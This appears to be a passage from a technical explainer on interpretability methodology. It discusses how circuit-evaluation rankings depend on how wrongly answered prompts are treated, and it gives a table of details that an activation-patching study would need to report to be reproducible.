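Small choices that analysts often leave out of their reports can change a ranking, such as how they handle prompts that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separated these prompts in MIB's data. For Gemma on the easier ARC questions, they made up 261 of the 1,188 prompts in the public test set. Averaging over all the prompts mixes the components that produce right answers with those that produce errors.

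Another analyst would need the following details to repeat the example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and numerical precision |
| Components | 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, each patched at all token positions together |
| Prompts | 200 pairs for ranking and 200 for testing, with the templates, the rule for making corrupted prompts, and the treatment of wrong answers |
| Output measure | Logit difference between the two names at the last position |
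| Intervention | Corrupted activation patched into the clean run |
| Signal | Activation difference times the gradient from the clean run, with the absolute value taken on each prompt before averaging |
| Cutoffs | Top 50 patched; an average effect of at least 0.1 counts as important, fixed in advance |
| Missed components | 2 important in a random sample of 100, so about 20 missed (95% interval 2 to 70) |
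| Stability | Rank intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples, and how often each component made the top 50 |
| Controls | Effects of all 99 layer-matched sets of heads, with MLPs tested separately |
| Tests of the set | Faithfulness of 0.875 and a loss of 0.625 on held-out prompts, plus the damage to other tasks |

If the signal is EAP-IG, the report should also give the number of steps and say whether the method blended the inputs or the activations. For mutual information, it should give the estimator, its settings and the result of a shuffled control. The analyst should publish the effect of every patched component on every prompt, including the 20 on the shortlist that turned out not to matter, so that others can apply a different threshold without rerunning the model.
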